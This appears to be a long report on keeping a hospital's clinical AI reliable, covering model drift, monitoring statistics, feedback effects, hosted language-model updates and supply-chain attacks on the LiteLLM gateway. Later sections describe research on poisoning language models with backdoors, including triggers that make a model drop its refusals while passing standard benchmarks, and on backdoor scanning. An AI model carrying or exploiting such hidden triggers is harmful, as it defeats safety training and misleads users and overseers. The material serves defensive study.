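Kolla and colleagues link the decline to the pandemic, but judging by their figures, the pandemic seems to explain only part of it. About two thirds of the decline came between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019, and the 90 days after the latter were nearly over when the pandemic reached US hospitals in force. Over the whole study, the share of veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. An algorithm that always flags 10% of people will raise more false alarms when fewer of them fall ill, even if it ranks them as well as ever. The algorithm's sensitivity,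 the share of bad outcomes it flagged in advance, was about 48% in both 2016 and 2020. At the 2016 sensitivity and the 2020 outcome rate, we would expect 14.4% of flags to be correct, which is almost exactly the observed figure, so most of this drift was a change in P(y).

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) found a different kind of decay in four systems at a large Russian healthcare organisation. Kopanitsa followed each system for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. The calibration slope in the table is 1 when the predicted risks are spread as widely as the real ones. When it is below 1, the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low.

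| System | AUC before launch | AUC in first six months | AUC later | Slope before launch | Slope in first six months | Slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

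The deterioration model closely resembles the hospital's. Its calibration worsened within six months while its AUC barely changed, so someone watching only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. The decline was associated much more strongly with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patient population. This is useful because a hospital can count missing inputs immediately, whereas confirmed outcomes took one to three days for the deterioration model and up to eight weeks for the diagnostic one. The study covers one organisation and shows associations, not causes. Some of the apparent decline may also come from staff acting on alerts and preventing the outcomes that would have confirmed them.

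Models built from the same data can degrade at different rates. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained three models on US veterans' operations from 2013 and tracked the models' performance for ten years. According to an automatic calibration check, the model for deaths needed two corrections, the one for pneumonia four and the one for readmissions six. Correcting a model for the whole population sometimes widened the gaps in performance between men and women or between Black and white patients, so hospitals need to check each group separately.

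*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which is still widely cited, reported that performance degraded over time in 91% of cases. The cases were 128 pairings of four standard model types with 32 datasets, so the figure is not an estimate of how many AI models in use degrade. Twenty-six of the datasets were about flight delays at airports or share prices. Only four came from health care, and they concerned waiting times, not illness. The more useful finding is that decay did not follow changes in the data in any simple way. One neural network did well for a year and then failed abruptly, while a simpler model on the same data stayed accurate.

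The other study, *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022), began as a technical supplement to a news investigation. The researchers could not obtain two companies' programs for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so they built their own models from the same kinds of input, using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. A neural network trained on 2008–2010 data with the inputs used by the company Epic had an AUC of 0.729 on patients from those years. The AUC fell to 0.723 for 2011–2013, 0.578 for 2014–2016 and 0.525, hardly better than guessing, for 2017–2019.

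The main cause was the hospital's switch in October 2015 to a new version of the international diagnosis codes, which the model had never seen. The score of a network retrained without the codes fell only from 0.716 to 0.671, and that of one that used mainly vital signs fell from 0.723 to 0.707. When Yang and colleagues mixed all the years at random for training and testing, the network scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them, so the codes had added almost nothing to accuracy. Mixing the years also hid the decay. The experiment provides little evidence about Epic's own product, which the company could have retrained, but it suggests that the merged kidney codes in the invented hospital could cause a similar problem.

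*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* expresses a similar decline in AUC as numbers of patients, for a sepsis model trained on data from 2008–2010 and used in 2017–2019. Among 100 people admitted to intensive care, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than expected from its original performance.

These results do not support a general estimate of how long a model stays reliable. They suggest that models often degrade slowly until something in their environment changes, so a forecast needs to be combined with alarms.

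### Alarms that watch the inputs

Input alarms are popular because they don't require outcome data and can work on the first day. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of values, such as last year's oxygen readings and this week's. For every possible cut-off, it calculates the share of each set at or below that value, and the result is the largest difference between the two shares. If 30% of last year's readings and 42% of this week's were 94 or lower, and no other cut-off gives a wider gap, the result is 0.12.

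Whether 0.12 sets off the alarm depends on the number of readings. For two sets of n readings each, the limit at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √(2/n). With 500 readings in each set the limit is 0.086, so 0.12 sets off the alarm, but with 100 the limit is 0.19 and it does not. With very large sets, the alarm would go off for differences too small to matter. When all 400 beds are full, the alert model produces 38,400 scores a day, which lowers the limit to about 0.01. The formula also assumes independent values, but one patient's 96 scores in a day are nearly identical, so it is better to use one score per patient.

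The population stability index sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin before and after. For every bin, the analyst multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, then adds up the results. If two bins go from 50/50 to 60/40:

(0.60 − 0.50) × ln(0.60/0.50) + (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.018 + 0.022 ≈ 0.04

A common rule of thumb treats an index below 0.1 as little change and one above 0.25 as a large change. By that rule 0.04 is negligible, but if the first bin holds the patients with high scores, nurses now have a fifth more alerts to answer. The index also misses movement within a bin. If one bin covers readings from 90 to 95, every patient in it could drop from 95 to 91 without changing the index.

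Both alarms can miss a dangerous change. Suppose the hospital treats 1,000 patients a month on its wards and introduces the anti-clotting drug, which prevents some deteriorations and causes others. The figures are invented.

| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients each month | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Deteriorate before the new drug | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Deteriorate after the new drug | 35 | 15 | 50 |

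The model's sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 70%, but the patients' readings and scores are distributed exactly as before, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the stability index are both zero. The outcome rate is also still 5%. Only comparing scores with outcomes would reveal the change.

An input alarm can also go off when the model is working properly. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model because nurses were getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that there were 43% more daily alerts three weeks after the first COVID-19 case in each health system than three weeks before it, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been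 right, though the study did not measure accuracy. Pausing the alerts could still have been reasonable, because nurses can respond to only a limited number, and hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, not for a new virus.

Input alarms are still worth having. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation using photographs of the retina, concludes that tests of input data can detect clinically relevant shifts, and recommends trying them on real past shifts before relying on them. For the hospital, the most useful input alarms are probably the simplest ones, because each points to something a person can check. They track how many readings are missing, how old the readings are, and whether a diagnosis code has appeared that the model does not recognise.

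### How many cases it takes to see a decline

Comparing scores with outcomes is the most direct check, but it is slow. Suppose the hospital knows that sensitivity was 0.80 at launch and wants to detect a fall to 0.70. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, counting apparent rises as well as falls. It also wants 80% power, which means that the test will detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. The number of true cases it needs is:

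n = [1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30)]² ÷ (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 137

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Only patients who deteriorate count towards sensitivity, so if 5% do, the hospital needs 137 ÷ 0.05, or about 2,740 patients. At 1,000 patients a month that takes almost three months, plus the time staff need to confirm the outcomes.

Small declines take far longer to detect. Detecting a fall in AUC from 0.80 to 0.75 requires about 528 true cases, or more than 10,000 patients. The calculation also treats the 0.80 as exact. If the hospital has to estimate it from an equally large sample at launch, it needs about 294 true cases in each period. A figure from another hospital is a poor substitute. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for the same model at four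 US health systems.

Small groups of patients are the hardest to protect. If one in 20 patients who deteriorate is on dialysis, the hospital will need more than four years to collect 137 such cases. Even with national data, Davis and colleagues' estimates for women were imprecise because 92% of the patients in the training year were men. For such groups, having a doctor review every missed case makes more sense than waiting for a statistical test.

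Testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm. A hospital that runs a separate test every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this problem because the analyst sets its alarm limit to control the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. The chart keeps a running total of how far results differ from what the model predicted, so random good and bad months tend to cancel out while a lasting decline builds up.

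The hospital should also credit the model only for alerts that came early enough to help, since an alert adds little after a doctor has already reacted. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the Epic Sepsis Model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but this fell to 63% when it could use only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it could use only data from before they ordered a blood culture.

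### When a useful model spoils its own labels

The alert model affects the records that the hospital uses to judge it, because nurses act on its alerts. In the invented table, 40 of the 150 patients with high scores would deteriorate without extra treatment. Suppose nurses answer the alerts and prevent half of these deteriorations. The records now show 20 deteriorations among patients with high scores and 10 among those with low scores. Sensitivity appears to have dropped from 80% to 67%, and the share of correct alerts from 27% to 13%, even though the model has not changed. The apparent drop would be larger if the nurses prevented more deteriorations.

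Retraining on these records would do harm. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so fewer of them fall ill. A new score fitted to the results would underestimate the risk for similar women, who might then go without aspirin.

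The hospital first has to decide what it wants to know. Outcome records can help show how patients are doing now that staff use the alerts. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) explains that causal questions, such as whether a particular patient would have deteriorated without the alert, require either experimental data or extra assumptions.

One approach is to look only at patients who received no extra treatment, since the alert did not alter their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can work for calibration if the analyst compares patients with similar scores. It also requires either that the decision to treat such patients had nothing to do with how they would have fared without treatment, or that the bias in that decision stays the same over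 time. The first condition is doubtful on a ward, where nurses notice things that the model cannot. The second fails if nurses gradually come to trust the alerts more. If they end up treating almost everyone with a high score, few untreated high-scoring patients will be left to compare, and the model's decline will take longer to detect.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prefer a hold-out set, a randomly chosen group of patients whose doctors do not see the score. Because the score does not affect these patients' treatment, their outcomes can be used for retraining as well as monitoring. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the total harm to patients grows in proportion to the population size to the power of two thirds, so eight times as many patients would mean only about four times as much harm.

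Withholding a warning about sudden deterioration is much harder to justify than withholding a score that guides the use of aspirin. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) says that withholding scores must not expose patients to an unacceptable risk of harm, but also that a hold-out set may be the only workable way to update a model if nobody has recorded how staff responded to its scores. The hospital can avoid most of this dilemma by planning ahead. It can run the model silently for a few months before launch, then switch on the alerts one ward at a time, so that the later wards provide clean comparisons. From the first day, it should record what staff did after each alert and when.

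Researchers are also developing tests for whether a model's predictions affect the outcomes it predicts. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes setting aside a batch of cases at regular intervals to check for this effect. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a method for distinguishing drift caused by the model from drift with outside causes.

When outcomes are slow to arrive, a substitute can help show whether a model is degrading. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. The language model can make mistakes too, so someone has to check a sample of the diagnoses it extracts.

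### Version changes in hosted language models

For the guideline assistant, the most likely sudden change is a new model from Provider A. Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and found that it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Part of that difference could be random, because a language model may answer the same question differently even when the model hasn't changed. The hospital should therefore ask each test question several times at the start to measure this random variation.

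Its ten test questions are too few. Suppose the contractor and the pharmacists write 200, each with a list of facts the answer must contain, such as the dose and the warning about kidney disease. The assistant answers them every night from a frozen copy of the library. If the answers change while the library, the prompt and the gateway stay the same, the model is probably the cause. A second run with the live library shows whether the whole system still works. Provider B's model needs its own run, since it can take over at any time.

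Comparing the answers question by question is more sensitive than comparing totals. If the assistant got 190 of 200 questions right last week and 182 this week, the drop from 95% to 91% could easily be chance. But if nine answers went from right to wrong and only one went from wrong to right, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

The hospital may want another language model to do the marking, but that model can also change. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) warn that a supplier's update creates a new version of an AI judge even if the product name stays the same. They cite an audit in which rewording the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9% to 79%. They also report that AI judges were little better than chance at detecting that a fact was missing from a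 clinical note. Because the hospital fears that answers will omit kidney warnings, a simple check against the list of required facts is safer than asking a judge whether an answer is complete. If the hospital does use a judge, it should regularly test the judge on a fixed set of answers that clinicians have already marked.

A fixed test set can miss rare failures. If an update spoils the answers to one question in 200, a random set of 200 questions has only a 63% chance of including one of the affected kind. The set also goes out of date as guidelines change and doctors start asking about new drugs. If the contractor keeps adjusting the prompt until the assistant passes, the score will rise whether or not the answers on the wards improve. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend basing release decisions on cases that played no part in choosing the new version. The hospital could keep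 50 questions that the contractor never sees, and replace any that have been used to guide a change.

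## Judging where training data, reference data and software could be compromised

Someone who tampers with data or software will usually try to avoid changing ordinary performance, so checks for drift may miss the tampering. If an attacker changed one dosing table in the guideline library, the assistant could still answer all 200 of its nightly test questions correctly, as long as none concerned that drug. The hospital therefore has to work out in advance where tampering is possible, what it could achieve and how anyone would detect it.

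### Five questions for each dependency

The analyst goes through the dependency inventory and asks five questions about every item that supplies data or software:

1. Who can write to it? The answer includes anyone who could take over an authorised person's account.
2. When does the hospital copy it? A check made before the copy offers no protection against a change made in between.
3. What could a change achieve?
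4. What check would notice the change?
5. How would the hospital undo it?

The following answers for four of the hospital's dependencies are all invented. The pretrained model is the embedding model behind the assistant's search. The contractor fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, using 20,000 past questions from doctors, each paired with a guideline passage that a doctor had marked as helpful.

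| Dependency | Who can write to it | When the hospital copies it | What a change could achieve | What would notice | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline library | Three pharmacists, the contractor, national guideline bodies | Sunday at midnight, when the contractor's software rebuilds the search index | Wrong dose with a correct-looking reference | Nothing, until a pharmacist checks a prescription | Restore the document, rebuild the index, contact doctors who saw the answer |
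| Fine-tuning records | Any doctor who marks a passage as helpful, the contractor | Twice a year | Searches about one drug return the wrong passage | A pharmacist who reads a sample of 100 records | Delete the records and train again from the original model |
| Pretrained embedding model | The publisher, or anyone who takes over the publisher's account | Once, at download | Searches containing a certain phrase skip a warning | A checksum, but only if the file changed after publication | Return to an older model and rebuild the index |
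| Gateway package | A developer unknown to the hospital | At every installation | Theft of passwords and patient details | A warning from a security company | Reinstall, and replace every password the gateway could read |

The library's timetable creates a risk that would not show up in a list of authorised editors. Someone with a pharmacist's password could change a dose late on Sunday and change it back on Monday morning. The assistant would then quote the wrong dose from its index all week, even though the library looked correct. To prevent this, the hospital could require a second pharmacist to approve each edit and have the indexing software reject any document without that approval.

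Some changes are much harder to undo than others. The contractor can rebuild an index in an evening, but can remove a bad record from a trained model only by retraining it. This is a good reason to keep facts that may change, such as doses, in the library instead of training a model on them. Reinstalling the gateway package is easy, but stolen passwords keep working until someone replaces them.

### Web data that changes between indexing and download

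Large training datasets have had the same timing problem. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined image datasets that were distributed as lists of web addresses rather than as images. Each user downloaded the images later, sometimes years after the publisher compiled the list. Some of the domain names had expired by then, so anyone could buy them and supply different images to every later user. The researchers calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets, for $60.

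They found a related weakness in datasets that include Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove a malicious edit quickly, but an edit made just before a scheduled copy stays in that copy. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite the 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens (words or parts of words). That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset.

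After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the image datasets began to include a hash for each image, and a popular download program added an option to reject images that no longer match. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in a random order so that nobody could time an edit to appear in the copy. Hash checks also reject images that a website has merely resized, and they can't detect an image that was already malicious when the publisher compiled the dataset.

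### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to describe data poisoning as a percentage of a model's training data. If an attacker had to control 0.1% of that data, as one earlier study assumed, larger models would be harder to poison because they are trained on much more text. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, published evidence against this assumption in October 2025.

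The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The documents created a backdoor in the model, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They also varied the amount of clean text and trained each combination three times, which made 72 models.

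The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion, which gives

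420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of that length to control 0.1% of the same training text, compared with about 7,000 for the smallest model. Assuming that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text therefore made the attack look 22 times harder on the large model, although it took the same number of documents on both. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution from the extra text.

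When the risk depends on the absolute number of poisoned records, collecting more clean data is no defence, and may even help an attacker by adding websites where poisoned text could enter. In the hospital's fine-tuning set, 250 bad records would be 1.25% of the total, and doubling the set would halve that share without necessarily making the model safer. It's more useful to know how many records one account can add. If a doctor's account can mark 50 passages a day, someone who stole the password could add 250 records in a working week, so the hospital should limit how many records it accepts from each account.

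Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended heavily on the number of poisoned examples and little on the number of clean ones, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. A similar experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result. The fine-tuned Llama models did about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard tests, so a hospital that relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

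The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour, and others may need more or fewer, so it is not a safety limit. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples during fine-tuning were enough to make a model treat chosen words as negative. The largest model they tested was also small compared with the leading commercial ones, and they placed the poisoned documents directly in the training data. A real attacker would have to get text past the filters that developers use to remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and might need to publish far more than 250 documents for 250 to get through.

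How long such a backdoor lasts is also uncertain. When the researchers gave other models a backdoor that made them switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that gibberish backdoors survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but their larger models had trained on less text than is realistic. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to survive in large models, but inserted the backdoors after pretraining.

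These numbers don't apply to the guideline library, because the assistant reads the library rather than being trained on it. One altered document is enough to compromise the assistant's answers, so the library is a more urgent concern for the hospital than Provider A's training data.

### Mistakes and propaganda already on the web

Bad data can reach a model without anyone breaking into a system. In 2025, Aaron Snoswell and colleagues traced the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to a scanning error that joined words from two neighbouring columns of a 1950s article. A mistranslation from Persian probably helped the phrase spread to later papers. When the researchers gave language models passages from the original articles to complete, GPT-3 and some later models produced the phrase, but older models did not. Such errors are hard to remove because many developers train on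 the same enormous web collections and few publish exactly what they used.

False medical information is more worrying. Daniel Alber and colleagues (2025, *Nature Medicine*) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training dataset with medical misinformation. Models trained on this data gave harmful answers more often but matched clean models on common medical benchmarks. The attack needed no trigger, so ordinary users would have received the harmful answers. The experiment used fairly small models and deliberately misleading text, so it shows that such harm is possible but doesn't measure how much the existing web causes.

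Some groups also publish misleading text in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, in about a third of its tests. In a later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, only 5% of the answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning. The chatbots referred to the network mainly on topics that few reliable sources covered.

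The difference probably comes largely from the choice of questions, since NewsGuard tested claims it already knew the network was spreading. Chatbots can also find such sites by searching the web, so neither result shows that the articles changed what a model learned in training. The evidence supports some concern about obscure topics but does not show that these campaigns have poisoned chatbots in general.

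The hospital is most exposed to such errors when the library is unavailable, so the assistant should then refer the doctor to a pharmacist instead of answering from the language model's general training. The hospital could also contaminate its own data. If a pharmacist pastes an incorrect summary from the assistant into a local guidance note and adds the note to the library, the assistant may later cite its own mistake as an approved source. The library should therefore record who wrote each document and whether AI helped.

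### March 2026: from a security scanner to an AI gateway

LiteLLM, the gateway mentioned earlier, is an attractive target because a gateway often holds the passwords, or keys, for several AI providers. In 2026, attackers got malicious code into its releases twice. The first attack began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for security flaws.

1. In late February, an attacker stole an access token, which works like a password, from Trivy's build system. Aqua announced the theft on March 1 and began to replace its credentials. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), the replacement took several days, and Aqua acknowledged that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy the new credentials.
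2. On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a Trivy component to malicious code, as Trend Micro reports. Anyone who requested one of those versions by its label now received the attackers' code.
3. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without fixing its version. In Dholakia and Jaff (2026), *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's founders explain that all the build steps shared one environment, which also contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner could read them.
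4. On March 24, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for software in the Python language. Version 1.82.8 followed soon afterwards. Both contained code that stole passwords and cloud credentials.

Dholakia and Jaff present the link to Trivy as their understanding at the time, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the attack to a token exposed through Trivy. The attackers uploaded the packages directly to the registry, without going through LiteLLM's build system. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* explains that the malicious code was only in the packages, so reviewing the public source code would not have revealed it.

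Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while the security blog lilMONSTER, citing PyPI's report, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. A cautious hospital would check whether it installed one of them at any time between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, the longer period that LiteLLM tells customers to check.

Installing fixed versions protected many users. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with everything it needs, specified the exact version of each dependency and was unaffected. People who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier were also safe. Those at risk had requested the newest version during that period or installed another package that did. The invented hospital's gateway always installs the newest version of one of its packages, so if that package had been LiteLLM, a routine reinstallation that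 morning would have installed the compromised version.

The total damage is uncertain. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that the attack exposed about 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines. CloudSEK describes these figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification, so they are not a count of confirmed thefts.

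### October 2026: the same package again

After March, LiteLLM separated its build steps, introduced short-lived publishing credentials and began signing its Docker images. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could approve a release. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the second attack succeeded because it started outside this protected process.

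1. On May 27, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that the exposed keys needed cancelling, but nobody cancelled the master key.
2. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the tool. Inside was a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the website where the company keeps its code. The tool needed only to propose code changes, but the token gave full control of every repository.
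3. The attacker used this access to collect more credentials, including tokens belonging to two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to get approval for a change to the release process and failed, then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. The process now took its code from a repository under the attacker's control.
5. On October 21, the attacker used one token to start a release and another to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed its rules so that any two engineers could do this, because it wanted to release fixes more often.

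LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. It was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The Docker images were available for longer, from 11:46 to 14:20, because the company had to wake the people who had access to that registry. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package. Within hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

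As before, users who had pinned an earlier version were safe, but those who used the Docker tags "latest" or "main-stable" were not, because both tags pointed to the malicious image. The word "stable" in a tag therefore doesn't guarantee that its contents stay the same.

The March repairs addressed the route the attackers had used that month. They protected the release process from a compromised scanner, but an owner's token could override that process, and one was stored in an experimental tool that few people would have considered part of the release process. The two-person rule also failed because one attacker held both people's tokens. Wang points out that the owner's token could have removed the stricter rule anyway, so relaxing the rule made the attack harder to notice but was probably not necessary for it to succeed.

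Both attacks depended on a credential that a company already knew about. Aqua replaced its credentials too slowly, and LiteLLM never cancelled its master key. So when the hospital learns that a password has leaked, someone should cancel it, then try it to confirm that it no longer works.

The hospital should also wait before drawing lessons from an incident. LiteLLM first said that the attacker had probably exploited a recently fixed flaw and found the tokens in log files. Two days after the attack, the company replaced this explanation with the one involving the master key. An analyst who acted only on the first explanation would have cleaned the logs and left old keys in place.

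### Which defences would have stopped these attacks

The table shows how well each of the usual defences would have worked against the poisoning cases and the LiteLLM attacks if the user had applied it alone.

| Defence | Trivy's redirected labels | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Web image replaced after indexing | Text poisoned before collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Only if fixed by hash | Yes | Yes | No | No |
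| Checksum | Yes, if recorded earlier | Not for a new version | Not for a new version | Yes | No |
| Signed provenance | Uncertain | Yes, if it had been in use | Only if the user checked the source | No | No |
| Waiting period | Not if counted from the version's original date | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Source limits | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Backdoor scanning | No | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

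Fixing a version means specifying exactly which release to install instead of accepting the newest. It worked for LiteLLM both times, but a version label alone is not enough if the label can be redirected, as Trivy's were. On GitHub, a label such as "version 0.30" can be moved to different code, so the user also has to specify the code's hash. The same applies to Docker labels. Fixed versions also keep old security flaws in place, so somebody has to be responsible for updating them. The hospital should fix the versions of both the gateway and everything it installs.

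A checksum is a hash that the user compares with one recorded earlier. A match proves that the file hasn't changed since then, not that it was clean to begin with. After the March attack, LiteLLM published checksums of earlier releases. These were useful because LiteLLM had also scanned each release for signs of the attack and compared its contents with the source code. If someone had downloaded version 1.107.0 in October and checked it against a checksum from the same registry, the two would have matched.

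Signed provenance also records which source code and build system produced a file. In March, the attackers bypassed the build system, so a user who required a valid record from it would have rejected both packages, but LiteLLM had no such records at the time. In October, the signature was valid because the real build system had made it, but Help Net Security reports that the build records for the Docker image listed the source as "Berri-AI", while the company's account is "BerriAI". A person could easily have missed the hyphen, but a program that compared the names would have stopped the installation.

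In November, LiteLLM (2026) stopped signing its releases with a stored key and switched to a method that doesn't need one. Attackers can no longer steal the key, but the change would not have prevented the October attack, which didn't require a stolen key.

A waiting period is probably the best value for the hospital. IT staff would install a new release only after it had been public for a week, which gives other people time to discover problems. Willison (2026) calls this "our best defense right now" against such attacks. Security companies spotted the October release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, and PyPI blocked it within two hours, so even a one-day wait would have been enough.

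The waiting period must start on the day the file appeared, not on the version's release date. Trivy's labels were already old when they became dangerous, so a check of their age would have passed them that day. PyPI has closed a similar gap by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. Waiting also misses malicious code that stays inactive for longer than the waiting period, and it delays urgent security fixes. The hospital needs a way to make exceptions for these fixes, with a second person to confirm that the fix is real.

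Source limits restrict where data or software may come from. They would not have prevented the attacks on Trivy or LiteLLM, since users had good reason to trust both sources. They are more useful for data. A developer could exclude websites that have changed owners since the publisher indexed them, and the hospital could accept guidelines only from the national bodies and its own pharmacists. These limits leave an attacker fewer places to insert text, but they do not protect against an attacker who has stolen a trusted person's password.

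All these checks can fail, so the hospital should also limit what a compromised gateway can do. The gateway needs to contact only the library and the two AI providers, so a firewall can block every other address. That would probably have stopped the malware in both attacks from sending out the stolen data, which went to addresses that imitated LiteLLM's own. The gateway should also hold as few passwords as possible, each with the narrowest permissions that work, to avoid what happened with LiteLLM's experimental tool.

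If a bad version gets through, the hospital should rebuild the gateway from a clean copy. In October, the malware ran every time Python started, so even a command to check whether it was installed could run it again.

### What scanning a model for backdoors can do

Scanning a model for backdoors is different from scanning software for malware, because a backdoor in a model is a pattern in billions of numbers rather than readable code. The best overview of how well backdoor scanning works comes from TrojAI, a research programme that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, began planning in 2019. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations use models whose training data they cannot see. Its final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

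The research teams developed two main ways to look for a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when the analyst has other models to compare, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's tests, especially as the models grew.

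Neither approach gives a simple answer. A method that works on image models often fails on language models. Scans can also find weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut like a deliberate backdoor. Such findings are still useful because the developer needs to fix the weakness whatever its origin. But when a scan does find a backdoor, no known method is certain to remove it without harming the model's normal performance.

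Large language models are the hardest case because the number of possible inputs is too large to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that these models make traditional detection methods obsolete, and recommend combining defences, including careful sourcing of data, records of where a model came from, filters on a running system and continuous monitoring.

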